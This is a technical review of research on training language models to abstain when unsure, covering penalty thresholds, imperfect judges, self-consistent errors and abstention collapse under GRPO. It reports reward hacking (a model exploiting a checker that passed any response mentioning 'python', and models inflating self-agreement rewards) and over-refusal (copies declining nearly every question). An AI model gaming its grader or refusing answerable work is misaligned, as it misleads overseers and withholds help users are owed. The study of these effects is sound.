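Agreement gives only a rough estimate of whether a claim is true. Piché and colleagues measured the average gap between a claim's estimated probability and how often such claims were true. For Llama 2, the gap was 0.30 on biographies and 0.29 on history. For Mistral, it was 0.28 and 0.25. The method of Tian and colleagues had larger gaps in all four cases, from 0.31 to 0.46. A gap of 0.3 can change many decisions. For example, if the estimates are 0.3 too high, a claim with a 0.2 chance of being true reaches a threshold of 0.5.

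The effect is easiest to calculate for a judge that passes or fails each claim. Let a be the share of false claims that it passes and b the share of true claims that it fails. A claim with probability p of being true then passes with probability

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, prove the same linear relation for rewards of 0 and 1. Training pays 1 for a pass and charges λ for a fail, so including the claim is worthwhile when its chance of passing exceeds t. As long as a + b is below 1, this gives

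p > (t − a)/(1 − a − b).

At t = 0.8, a judge with a = b = 0.1 raises the effective threshold to 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. A model that includes claims with a 0.85 chance of being true would lose points under this judge, although a perfect judge would reward it.

The two kinds of error don't cancel if their rates are equal. Wrongly failing a true claim lowers the score by 1 + λ points and wrongly passing a false one raises it by the same amount, but most claims near a high threshold are true, so more are wrongly failed than wrongly passed. The threshold stays at t only if a = λb, where a is the share of false claims passed and b is the share of true claims failed. At λ = 4, passing 40% of false claims would offset failing 10% of true ones. The model becomes too cautious if a is below λb and too bold if a is above it.

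If b is at least 1 − t, which equals 1/(1 + λ), the effective threshold is 1 or more, and no claim qualifies, however certain. This explains the earlier example of a grader that fails 5% of right answers at λ = 20. Even if it passes no false claims, the threshold is 0.952/0.95, or just over 1. Making the grader more lenient towards false claims would not help, because a does not affect the reward for a claim that is certainly true.

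*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collected error rates from 58 studies of automated judges. The next table applies the formula to four of its examples. The rubric judges decided whether answers met each item on a list of criteria, and a panel of stronger models provided the reference verdicts. None of these judges checked biographies, so the table only illustrates the effect of realistic error rates.

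| Judge | a | b | Threshold at λ = 1 (t = 0.5) | λ = 4 (t = 0.8) | λ = 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based maths checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.56 | 0.89 | no claim qualifies |
| Language model checking maths | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.33 | 0.92 | no claim qualifies |
| Weak judge, medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Weak judge, science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

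The same judge can be too lenient at one penalty and too strict at another. For example, the language model that checks maths would encourage guesses at λ = 1 and suppress most claims at λ = 4.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning down. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark after researchers reversed the verdicts for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% when all the verdicts were right. But in such training the model cannot abstain. The same judge scores every answer, so better answers still score higher on average. An abstention scores 0 whatever the judge does, so even random errors can shift the threshold. With a = b = 0.4, the threshold would remain 0.5 at λ = 1, but at λ = 4 abstaining would always score better on average than making a claim.

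A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them. Cai and colleagues replace each verdict v, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with (v − a)/(1 − a − b). This restores the true reward on average. With an additive utility, changing the penalty has the same effect on the threshold. If a = b = 0.1, a developer who wants t = 0.8 should set the penalty for a threshold of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74, which is 2.85 instead of 4. In the example with λ = 20 and b = 0.05, the right penalty is 9.5.

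The correction assumes that the error rates are the same for every claim and stay constant during training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge without an answer key recognised 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. That raises a from 0.32 to 0.83. At λ = 4, a claim that is certainly false would then earn 0.83 − 4 × 0.17 = 0.15 points on average.

Models can also learn to give responses that a judge wrongly accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with arithmetic problems in which the checker passed any response containing the word "python". Training reduced the share of correct answers to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was accurate. Models writing biographies could similarly exploit a judge that accepts vague praise, a flaw that could arise without anyone introducing it deliberately.

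### Errors that every sample repeats

Agreement between a model's answers cannot expose a false claim that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call such claims self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They compared a model's main answer with 15 further samples and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. Across nine Llama and Qwen models, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models got larger, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

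Tan and colleagues then tested semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5. On science questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy scored 0.88 for errors that varied and 0.46 for self-consistent errors, which means the model's repeated mistakes were rated as slightly less suspicious than its correct answers.

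One example in Piché and colleagues' paper looks like an error of this kind. Their models variously dated the Battle of Delaware Bay to 1652, 1776 and 1777, and agreement checks can detect that inconsistency. But most of the answers that did not abstain called the battle a turning point, or something close to it, and this claim remained after training had removed the dates. The battle took place in April 1782, months after the British surrender at Yorktown, so it can hardly have been a turning point in the war.

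Raising the penalty doesn't remove such claims, because their estimated probability is close to 1. Suppose a model makes 100 claims with complete agreement, and 92 of them are true. Their estimated utility is 100 at every λ, but their actual utility falls from 84 at λ = 1 to −68 at λ = 20. The threshold at λ = 20 is 0.952, which should exclude claims that are right only 92% of the time, but the model's estimates don't separate the 8 false claims from the rest.

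Cai and colleagues' correction doesn't solve the problem either, because *a* depends on the claim. It is near 0 for a false claim that appears in one draft and near 1 for a false claim that appears in all of them. Gupta and Joshi report that a version of the correction failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates.

Training can make this worse if the verdicts come from the model as it changes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, describes training on majority votes, in which the model's most common answer serves as the answer key. Accuracy can improve at first and then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own labels, because it can always increase agreement by giving the same answer more often. Gupta and Joshi describe one such run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48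 within 260 training steps, while the reward kept rising.

Piché and colleagues avoided this loop by calculating all the utilities from the original model's drafts before training began, so the model could not raise its reward by making its later samples more alike. However, nothing checked the new text the model wrote during training.

A second model can catch some of the errors that a model makes consistently. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activations of both the answering model and a second model. Compared with using only the answering model's activations, this raised the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors on trivia questions from 0.85 to 0.93.

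Adding many models helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. A standard formula for correlated measurements gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

Errors were even more strongly related among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. This is consistent with the 9.6% overlap, which counts only identical errors that two models repeat in every sample. If several models learned the same misconception from the same web pages, their agreement would be as misleading as agreement between one model's drafts. Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions in the training data may cause self-consistent errors, but they did not test this.

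### Verdicts from outside the model

Newer training methods for long answers mostly check claims against retrieved text. The VeriScore reward and Binary RAR both do this, and Luo and colleagues chose them as representative reinforcement-learning baselines.

For Binary RAR, Chen, Asai and colleagues collected the evidence before training. For each prompt, they used a reference response as a Google search query and stored up to ten web pages. During training, a program picked the eight most relevant passages from those pages, and Qwen3-32B checked whether they contradicted the model's response. This check was two to four times as fast as checking each claim with VeriScore, because Qwen3-32B processed each response only once.

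Because the stored pages were found by searching with the reference response, they may not cover something that only the model mentions. A check that looks for contradictions can then pass false claims about it, which raises a in the threshold formula. VeriScore and FActScore require support, so they more often make the opposite error of rejecting true claims that the pages omit, which raises b. At a high penalty, requiring support can therefore make a model abstain even on facts it could state correctly.

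Li and colleagues use outside evidence only before reinforcement learning, which then needs no retrieval. They check claims from the starting model's answers against the evidence, then use the results to build a checklist and to train a separate model that scores truthfulness. Unlike relying on agreement, checking against evidence can teach the scoring model that a frequently repeated claim is false. But the scoring model learned from the starting model's claims, so its scores may become less accurate as the trained model begins to make different claims.

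A few outside checks may be enough to keep agreement useful. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of majority-vote training in which correct labels for a carefully chosen 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but labels for a random 20% did not. In another study, weighting votes with an unreliable outside checker worked better than plain majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Both results come from training on reasoning problems, so they may not carry over to biographies.

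Some researchers still use agreement alone. *Do I Really Know?*, a 2026 paper on self-verification, includes a baseline that needs no training: the model answers only if at least half of its further samples support its first answer. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, also from 2026, rewards reasoning steps that agree with the model's other attempts, weighting each attempt according to the reward for its final answer. It targets errors that a model makes because something in the context misleads it, even though it has the relevant knowledge. Agreement works only when the other attempts contain the right fact, which is likely in these cases.

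## How does behaviour change as the penalty rises?

In theory, raising the penalty λ makes a model decline more questions, starting with those it is least likely to answer correctly. Every declined question removes a possible right answer as well as a possible wrong one. The cost of the extra caution is the ratio

k = right answers lost / wrong answers avoided.

A model gains λ points for each error it avoids by abstaining and loses one point for each right answer it withholds. If it withholds k right answers for every error it avoids, abstaining more often raises its score only if k is less than λ.

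The threshold rule also predicts a range for k, the number of right answers lost for each wrong answer avoided. If the model has probability q of being right on a question, declining it loses q right answers and avoids 1 − q wrong ones on average, a ratio of q/(1 − q). When the penalty rises from λ₁ to λ₂, the model should start declining the questions whose ratio lies between λ₁ and λ₂, so k should lie between them too. In the 100-question example, raising λ from 0 to 1 lost 9 right answers and avoided 21 wrong ones, so k was 0.43. Raising λ from 1 to 4 gave a k of 2.33.

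If k is above this range, the more cautious model has declined questions it should have answered. If k is below it, the less cautious model has answered questions it should have declined. A model that declined at random would lose right and wrong answers in proportion to how often it gives each. These comparisons are approximate, because two separately trained models may also give different answers to the same question.

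### Claims in biographies and histories

Piché and colleagues tested their ReSearch procedure at a range of target accuracies t, and the penalty λ changed with t. They used Llama 2 and Mistral, with 400 validation subjects for each task.

As the accuracy target rose, the models went from making many claims with more errors to making a few that were very likely to be true. This trade-off was better than the untrained models achieved with either the ordinary or the cautious prompt. But Llama 2 was poorly calibrated for targets above 0.7 (a penalty of about 2.3), so a developer who asked it for 90% accuracy could not rely on getting it. False claims that appear in every draft probably contribute to the poor calibration.

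Piché and colleagues present this sweep as evidence about the datasets that the search can generate. Their main results for trained models all use t = 0.5, so the sweep does not show how closely a trained model would follow a higher target. At that setting, Mistral trained with RLOO lost only 1.2 true claims per biography prompt while avoiding 8.8 false ones (k = 0.14), and Llama 2 lost no true claims.

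Under the inclusion rule, a model should make fewer claims about subjects it knows less well. When most of the trained models answered, however, they made about as many claims about obscure subjects as about famous ones. They limited errors mainly by declining whole prompts. Some Mistral versions did make fewer claims about less familiar subjects. The one trained by supervised fine-tuning averaged 12 claims for the best-known subjects and 10 for the least known. Piché and colleagues note that asking the models for up to four sentences may have affected these counts.

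### Medical questions

Mohamadi and colleagues' method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses ordinary reinforcement learning with the 1, 0 and −λ reward and trains a separate copy of the model for each penalty. Most of their experiments use logic puzzles and mathematics, but they also trained Qwen3-1.7B on 25,600 four-option questions from MedMCQA, which draws on medical entrance exams. Many of these questions ask for a fact that the model either remembers or doesn't.

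All the copies started from the same checkpoint, which had been trained briefly to answer in the right format. The prompt stated the penalty and offered "I don't know" as a fifth option. Before penalty training, changing the stated penalty from 1 to 5 hardly affected how often the model declined to answer, so the differences between the copies come from that training.

Mohamadi and colleagues tested the copies on 4,183 other MedMCQA questions and on 1,273 questions from MedQA, a dataset they had not used in training. MedQA questions describe a patient at length and have a median of 114 words, compared with 11 for MedMCQA. In the table, k compares each copy with the one in the row above. The shares of right and declined answers are calculated from the reported coverage and wrong-answer rates.

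| Test | λ | Right | Wrong | Declined | Conditional accuracy | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 0 | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0.0% | 50.1% | |
| | 1 | 31.9% | 21.9% | 46.2% | 59.3% | 0.65 |
| | 2 | 15.9% | 5.2% | 78.9% | 75.5% | 0.96 |
| | 5 | 6.3% | 0.9% | 92.8% | 87.0% | 2.26 |
| MedQA | 0 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.0% | 52.5% | |
| | 1 | 42.8% | 32.8% | 24.4% | 56.6% | 0.66 |
| | 2 | 18.9% | 7.1% | 74.0% | 72.8% | 0.93 |
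| | 5 | 4.8% | 0.8% | 94.4% | 85.7% | 2.25 |

These results closely match the theory. Conditional accuracy is above the threshold for every penalised copy on both tests, and four of the six values of k fall in the predicted range. The other two, for the step from λ = 1 to λ = 2, are just below 1, which suggests that the λ = 1 copy was still answering some questions it should have declined. On MedMCQA, it scores 10.0 points per 100 questions at λ = 1, while the λ = 2 copy would score 10.7 at the same penalty.

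However, between λ = 0 and λ = 5, the model lost 43.8 right answers per 100 MedMCQA questions to avoid 49.0 wrong ones. Over that range k is 0.89, not much better than the 1.0 that declining at random would give. The copy trained at λ = 5 kept only an eighth of the right answers. The training may not be at fault, because a model with 1.7 billion parameters may reach more than 83% confidence on few medical questions.

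A second check supports this reading. Mohamadi and colleagues examined the 2,020 MedMCQA questions that the λ = 1 copy declined in at least half of 16 attempts. The λ = 0 copy was right 37.6% of the time on these questions, compared with about 62% on the rest. The λ = 1 copy therefore tended to decline questions that the model was more likely to get wrong. But the two groups are not far apart, and a blind guess among four options would be right 25% of the time.

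At λ = 10, the model declined 99.6% of MedMCQA questions and 99.5% of MedQA questions. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that the threshold for answering at this penalty is 90.9%, higher than the conditional accuracy of any of their medical copies. Near-total refusal may therefore be close to the best policy. However, the 87.0% accuracy at λ = 5 is an average, so the model could still get a small group of questions right more than 91% of the time, and the λ = 10 copy would be wrong to decline those.

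### Varying the reward for abstaining

Jha and colleagues varied the reward r for abstaining. They also used MedMCQA, and trained Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, a small IBM model, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 8,000 questions. The table shows the penalty equivalent to each r and again compares each trained copy with the one above it. "Untrained" means the original model, given "I don't know" as a fifth option.

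| Model | r | λ | Right | Wrong | Declined | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | Untrained | | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% | |
| | −0.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0.0% | |
| | −0.25 | 0.6 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 0.61 |
| | 0 | 1 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% | 0.78 |
| | 0.3 | 1.86 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 2.50 |
| Qwen | Untrained | | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% | |
| | −0.5 | 0.33 | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0.0% | |
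| | −0.25 | 0.6 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% | 0.10 |
| | 0 | 1 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% | 0.68 |
| | 0.3 | 1.86 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% | 0.46 |

Both models abstained more often as r rose, but by very different amounts. At λ = 1, Granite answered about a fifth of the questions and Qwen more than four-fifths. A developer can't predict from the penalty alone what share of questions a model will answer, because that also depends on what the model knows and how training went.

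Comparing only the trained copies makes the method look better than it is for Qwen. The untrained model answered 27.3% of questions wrongly. The copy trained at λ = 1 answered 27.0% wrongly, but gave almost ten fewer right answers per 100 questions. Scored at λ = 1, the untrained model gets 38.1 per 100 questions and the trained one 28.7. Training at λ = 1.86 reduced wrong answers by 17.0 points, but also reduced right answers by 17.4 points. These figures are uncertain because the test set had only about 100 questions, so a percentage near 50 has a standard error of about 5 points.

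Jha and colleagues also taught Granite to abstain by supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the training answers with "I don't know". Abstention on MedMCQA then rose from 3% to 73% as r went from −0.5 to 0. In another version, based on *R-Tuning*, they replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong. Abstention then stayed between 4% and 8% for every r from −0.5 to 0.1.

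On MATH, a set of competition problems with open-ended answers, the untrained Granite almost never abstained. Reinforcement learning alone at r = −0.25 didn't change that, but it raised right answers from 46.0% to 66.0%. When Granite was trained first on random abstentions and then by reinforcement learning at r = −0.5, it got 35.0% right and 26.0% wrong and declined 39.0%. Jha and colleagues present this as halving the untrained model's errors while losing about 10 points of accuracy. Compared with the model trained by reinforcement learning alone, however, it gave 31 fewer right answers and 8 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. That trade-off is worthwhile only if λ is above 3.9, whereas r = −0.5 corresponds to a λ of one-third.

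### Open questions about facts

Multiple-choice tests make abstaining look worse than open questions do. When a model knows nothing about a four-option question, abstaining loses one right answer for every three errors avoided, so k, the ratio of the two, can hardly fall below 0.33. Blind guesses at open questions are almost never right, so k can be much lower.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used open-ended questions and fixed the penalty at λ = 1. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other benchmarks. The models answered from memory in one setting and could also read retrieved pages in the other. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct graded the answers against reference answers.

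For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained copies with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. Abstaining then earns the same reward as an error, which is equivalent to setting λ = 0. The table gives the average percentages of right and wrong answers over the four benchmarks, and k compares the two trained copies.

| Setting | Model | Untrained | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
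| Memory only | Llama | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 | 0.13 |
| | Qwen | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 | 0.17 |
| Retrieved pages | Llama | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 | 0.27 |
| | Qwen | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 | 0.29 |

When answering from memory, Llama lost one right answer for every seven or eight errors it avoided. If it had declined at random, it would have lost more than four times as many right answers per error avoided (k = 0.58). The λ = 1 copy gave 1.1 points fewer right answers than the untrained Llama and 32.6 points fewer wrong ones. With retrieved pages, it gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the untrained model, probably because training also taught it to use the pages better.

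The λ = 1 models did worse than their averages suggest on MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require several facts in sequence. Answering from memory, the λ = 1 Llama was right on 8.2% of these questions and wrong on 16.0%. Its conditional accuracy was about 34%, below the 50% threshold, so it would have scored higher by declining every question. All four λ = 1 combinations of model and setting scored below 0 on MuSiQue. The models had been trained only on CRAG, and their caution did not transfer fully to harder questions of a different form.

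Wei and colleagues also varied the abstention reward for Llama on CRAG with retrieved pages. The last two columns of the table give each copy's score at two penalties, in points per 100 questions.

| r | λ in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Scored at λ = 1 | Scored at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | **37.2** | −1.6 |
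| 0.5 | 3 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | **3.1** |

They conclude that a neutral reward for abstaining gives the best balance because it scores highest in the λ = 1 column, but that column uses the same penalty as the neutral reward. For a user who considers an error three times as bad as a right answer is good, the copy trained with r = 0.5 is better. Moving from λ = 1 to λ = 3 lost 6.1 right answers and avoided 3.6 wrong ones. That is 1.7 right answers lost for each wrong one avoided (k = 1.7), which is within the predicted range.

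### Logic puzzles

Mohamadi and colleagues tested the widest range of penalties, training copies of Qwen3-1.7B on the puzzles about liars and truth-tellers at λ = 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. They used 80,000 training puzzles, each about five, six or seven people. About a third of the puzzles, which they label hard, have much more complicated statements than the rest.

Without a penalty, the model got about 84% of the puzzles right and 16% wrong. At λ = 1 it got 77.5% right and 3% wrong and declined 19.5%, so k was about 0.5. At λ = 10 it got roughly 66% right and 0.5% wrong and declined 33%, as inferred from the reported scores. Between λ = 1 and λ = 10, the model lost about four right answers for each additional error it avoided. This ratio is within the predicted range, but there were few errors left to avoid.

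Copies trained with penalties from 1 to 10 also abstained more often on hard puzzles, declining to answer roughly 60% to 95% of them, compared with 5% to 15% of the easy ones.

At λ = 10 the model reached this behaviour only after a period of declining nearly every puzzle. About 80 steps into a run of 312, it was declining 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300 that rate had fallen to 10%, while the rate for hard puzzles stayed above 95%. Mohamadi and colleagues take the recovery as evidence that the model was learning which puzzles to attempt, not losing the ability to solve them. The run would have looked like a failure if they had stopped it at step 80. The λ = 20 copy never recovered and ended up declining everything. Other researchers have also seen this kind of abstention collapse, for several different reasons.

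The puzzles are a good test of the reward because each has one answer, a program can check it without error, and a random guess about five people has only a 1 in 32 chance of being right. The results show that a penalty alone can teach a model to decline selectively, without labels for the puzzles it should decline.

The puzzle results provide much less evidence about missing knowledge, because the prompt contains everything needed to solve each puzzle. The model lacks a finished argument instead. At the start of training, about 90% of its responses to hard puzzles exceeded the limit of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). The penalty for an unfinished response was 1.5λ, more than for a wrong answer, while declining carried no penalty. The prompt also included an instruction to decline if the model could not finish in time. The model could therefore learn to give up on long problems without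 judging whether its answer would be right.

The model's explanations fit this account. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions, and in 59% of them the model gave time or effort as the reason. In another 23% it called the puzzle too hard, and in 14% it mentioned a contradiction in the reasoning. The λ = 0 copy solved one puzzle on every attempt, but the λ = 10 copy declined it 72% of the time, once after working through nearly all of a correct solution. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, but none of this behaviour resembles a failure to recall a fact, such as a date of birth.

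### Competition mathematics

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-4B on 3,994 of the harder MATH problems and tested it on 2,538 others, with 16 attempts at each.

| λ | Right | Wrong | Declined | Conditional accuracy | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% | |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% | 9.2 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% | 4.8 |
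| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% | 7.6 |

Between λ = 0 and λ = 10, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75% and abstention rose to 34.4%. Overall, the model lost 2.9 right answers for each error avoided, but it lost far fewer at the first increase in λ, which removed more than half of the avoidable errors and lost less than one right answer per 100 problems. Part of that improvement came from malformed answers, which count as wrong. They fell from 1.6% to 0.2%, probably because their penalty is also proportional to λ and is therefore zero at λ = 0.

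Raising λ from 1 to 2 reduced right answers by 1.8 points and errors by only 0.2 points, a ratio far outside the predicted range. A difference of 0.2 points is too small to give a reliable ratio, but the increase clearly helped little. At λ = 5, about a fifth of the answers marked wrong were correct and differed from the reference only in notation, such as two ways of typing the same fraction.

The λ = 1 copy abstained mostly on mathematics problems that the model tends to get wrong. It declined 154 problems in at least half of its attempts, and the λ = 0 copy was right on 33.6% of those, compared with 88.5% of all the mathematics problems. The gap was smaller on the medical questions, where the λ = 0 copy was right on 37.6% of the declined questions and 50.1% overall. The model could separate the mathematics problems into a large group it nearly always solved and a small group it usually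 failed, but there were few medical questions it could answer reliably.

Mohamadi and colleagues scored every copy at every penalty, as they did for the puzzles. The values below are averages per problem from a separate test with one attempt at each problem. The best value in each column is in bold.

| Trained at | Scored at λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | **0.890** | 0.781 | 0.671 | 0.344 | −0.202 |
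| λ = 1 | 0.883 | **0.818** | **0.753** | 0.558 | 0.233 |
| λ = 2 | 0.868 | 0.809 | 0.749 | **0.571** | 0.273 |
| λ = 5 | 0.841 | 0.785 | 0.729 | 0.561 | 0.282 |
| λ = 10 | 0.640 | 0.615 | 0.591 | 0.516 | **0.392** |

The copy trained at the scoring penalty scores highest in three of the five columns and within 0.01 of the highest score in the other two. Copies trained at neighbouring penalties score nearly the same, so a developer who is unsure whether λ should be 2 or 5 loses little by choosing the wrong one. A large mismatch lowers the score much more. At λ = 10, the copy trained without a penalty scores below 0, and the λ = 10 copy loses a quarter of a point per problem when errors carry no penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues used the same test problems to decide when to stop each training run, so all these scores are probably slightly too high.

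### From cautious to bold models

Mohamadi and colleagues propose a cascade of copies trained at different penalties. The λ = 10 copy receives each question first. If it abstains, the question goes to the λ = 5 copy, then to those trained at 2, 1 and 0, until one answers. The table shows the results on MATH if the cascade stops after each stage. The last column gives the number of additional correct answers per additional error at each new stage.

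| Last copy in the cascade | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average queries | Gained per added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 1.00 | |
| λ = 5 | 82.6% | 5.4% | 12.0% | 1.34 | 7.5 |
| λ = 2 | 86.7% | 6.2% | 7.1% | 1.46 | 4.7 |
| λ = 1 | 88.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% | 1.53 | 2.9 |
| λ = 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 1.58 | 0.5 |

A stage is worth adding only if the number in the last column is above the user's penalty. At λ = 5, the cascade should stop after its second copy. Even at λ = 1, the unpenalised copy is not worth adding, because it adds about two errors for each right answer.

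The full cascade gets 90.0% of the problems right with 1.58 queries on average. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the λ = 0 copy gets 91.1% right but needs ten times as many queries. However, the cascade gets about the same utility score as a single well-chosen copy. With the best stopping point, it scores 81.7 per 100 problems at λ = 1, 74.8 at λ = 2 and 55.8 at λ = 5. The λ = 1 copy alone scores 81.4, 75.1 and 56.4 at the same penalties. The cascade does allow the stopping point to be chosen after training, and it provides a natural place to hand a question to a person.

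On the puzzles, asking the same copy again works better than using the full cascade. When Mohamadi and colleagues repeated each declined puzzle up to 64 times, the λ = 1 copy's right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and its wrong answers from 3% to 7%. The full cascade got 88.1% right and 11.5% wrong. On MATH, allowing up to 16 attempts raised the λ = 1 copy's right answers from 87.6% to 90.3%.

Repetition helps when a new attempt can find a solution that the last one missed. Mohamadi and colleagues tested it on puzzles and mathematics, but it could easily produce wrong answers to questions of fact. Suppose a model doesn't know someone's birthday, and it declines to answer 90% of the time and guesses the other 10%. After 16 attempts, there is an 81% chance that it has guessed at least once, and the procedure would return that guess as the answer.

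## Why can training end in constant refusal or ignore the penalty's size?

In theory, the penalty λ determines which questions a model should answer. But a training algorithm isn't given the average score of answering. It samples a few responses, compares their rewards and adjusts the model, and the comparison can discard information about the rewards. As a result, models trained with very different penalties may behave alike, or a model may learn to decline every question, as in the λ = 20 puzzle run.

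### How GRPO compares responses

Many experiments with three-way rewards use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Like RLOO, it compares several responses to the same question and makes those with a positive advantage A more probable. GRPO calculates the advantage as

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation,

where R is a response's reward and the group contains all G responses to the question, often eight. It also caps the size of each update.

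The division by the standard deviation is group normalisation. Suppose the model declines a question twice and answers it wrongly six times.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for an abstention | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for a wrong answer | −1 | −10 |
| Group mean | −0.75 | −7.5 |
| Group standard deviation | 0.433 | 4.33 |
| **Advantage of an abstention** | **1.73** | **1.73** |
| **Advantage of a wrong answer** | **−0.58** | **−0.58** |

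A tenfold penalty makes both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation ten times larger, so it cancels. He and colleagues show that this happens in every group with exactly two different rewards. If a share ρ of the responses gets the higher reward, the advantages are

A_high = √((1 − ρ)/ρ) and A_low = −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

Neither formula contains the rewards. In the example, ρ is 1/4, which gives advantages of √3 and −√(1/3). If all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

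The size of λ therefore matters only in groups that contain a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and even there its effect is limited. The next table shows the advantages for a group with one right answer, two abstentions and five wrong answers.

| Response | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2.12 | 1.42 | 1.29 |
| Abstention | 0.71 | 1.22 | 1.29 |
| Wrong answer | −0.71 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

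Raising λ from 1 to 10 hardly changes how strongly training discourages wrong answers. It mainly makes training favour an abstention almost as much as a right answer. He et al. found that groups with all three outcomes were rare in training and became rarer, while groups with a single reward value eventually dominated.

### One attempt among seven abstentions

When a model declines most of the time, a group of eight may contain just one attempt. The attempt's advantage is √7, or 2.65, if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. If the model has probability q of being right, the average advantage of answering is therefore 2.65 · (2q − 1), which is positive when q is above 0.5, the threshold for λ = 1.

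*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for any group size. At λ = 4.5, the model should answer only if its chance of being right, q, is above 0.82. An attempt with q = 0.7 loses 0.65 points on average, but GRPO still makes such attempts more probable when they are rare. Once they are common enough for a group to contain several, GRPO makes them less probable, as it should. The two effects balance at an answer rate of roughly 1/G, where G is the group size. For questions with q between 0.5 and 0.82, the group size, not λ, therefore determines how often the model answers.

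With a penalty below 1, the error is instead to abstain from questions worth answering. At λ = 0.25, a question with q = 0.4 is worth answering, but once attempts are rare, GRPO makes them even rarer.

### Groups without a right answer

Abstention collapse can begin much earlier, while the model still answers most questions. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled eight responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Only groups with at least one abstention and one attempt can affect abstention, and most of these contained no correct answer. In such groups, abstaining has a positive advantage if it earns even slightly more than an error.

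A tiny reward for abstaining can therefore have a large effect. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0.05 and a wrong answer 0, so λ is about 0.05. A question with q = 0.1 is worth attempting, because an attempt earns twice as much on average as an abstention. In a group with two abstentions and six attempts, there is a 53% chance that all six attempts are wrong, and in that case each abstention has an advantage of 1.73. If one attempt is right, the advantage of abstaining is only −0.27. The average over all possible results is about 0.76, so GRPO pushes the model to decline a question it should attempt. If the algorithm only subtracted the group mean, the average would be −0.04, which would correctly discourage abstaining.

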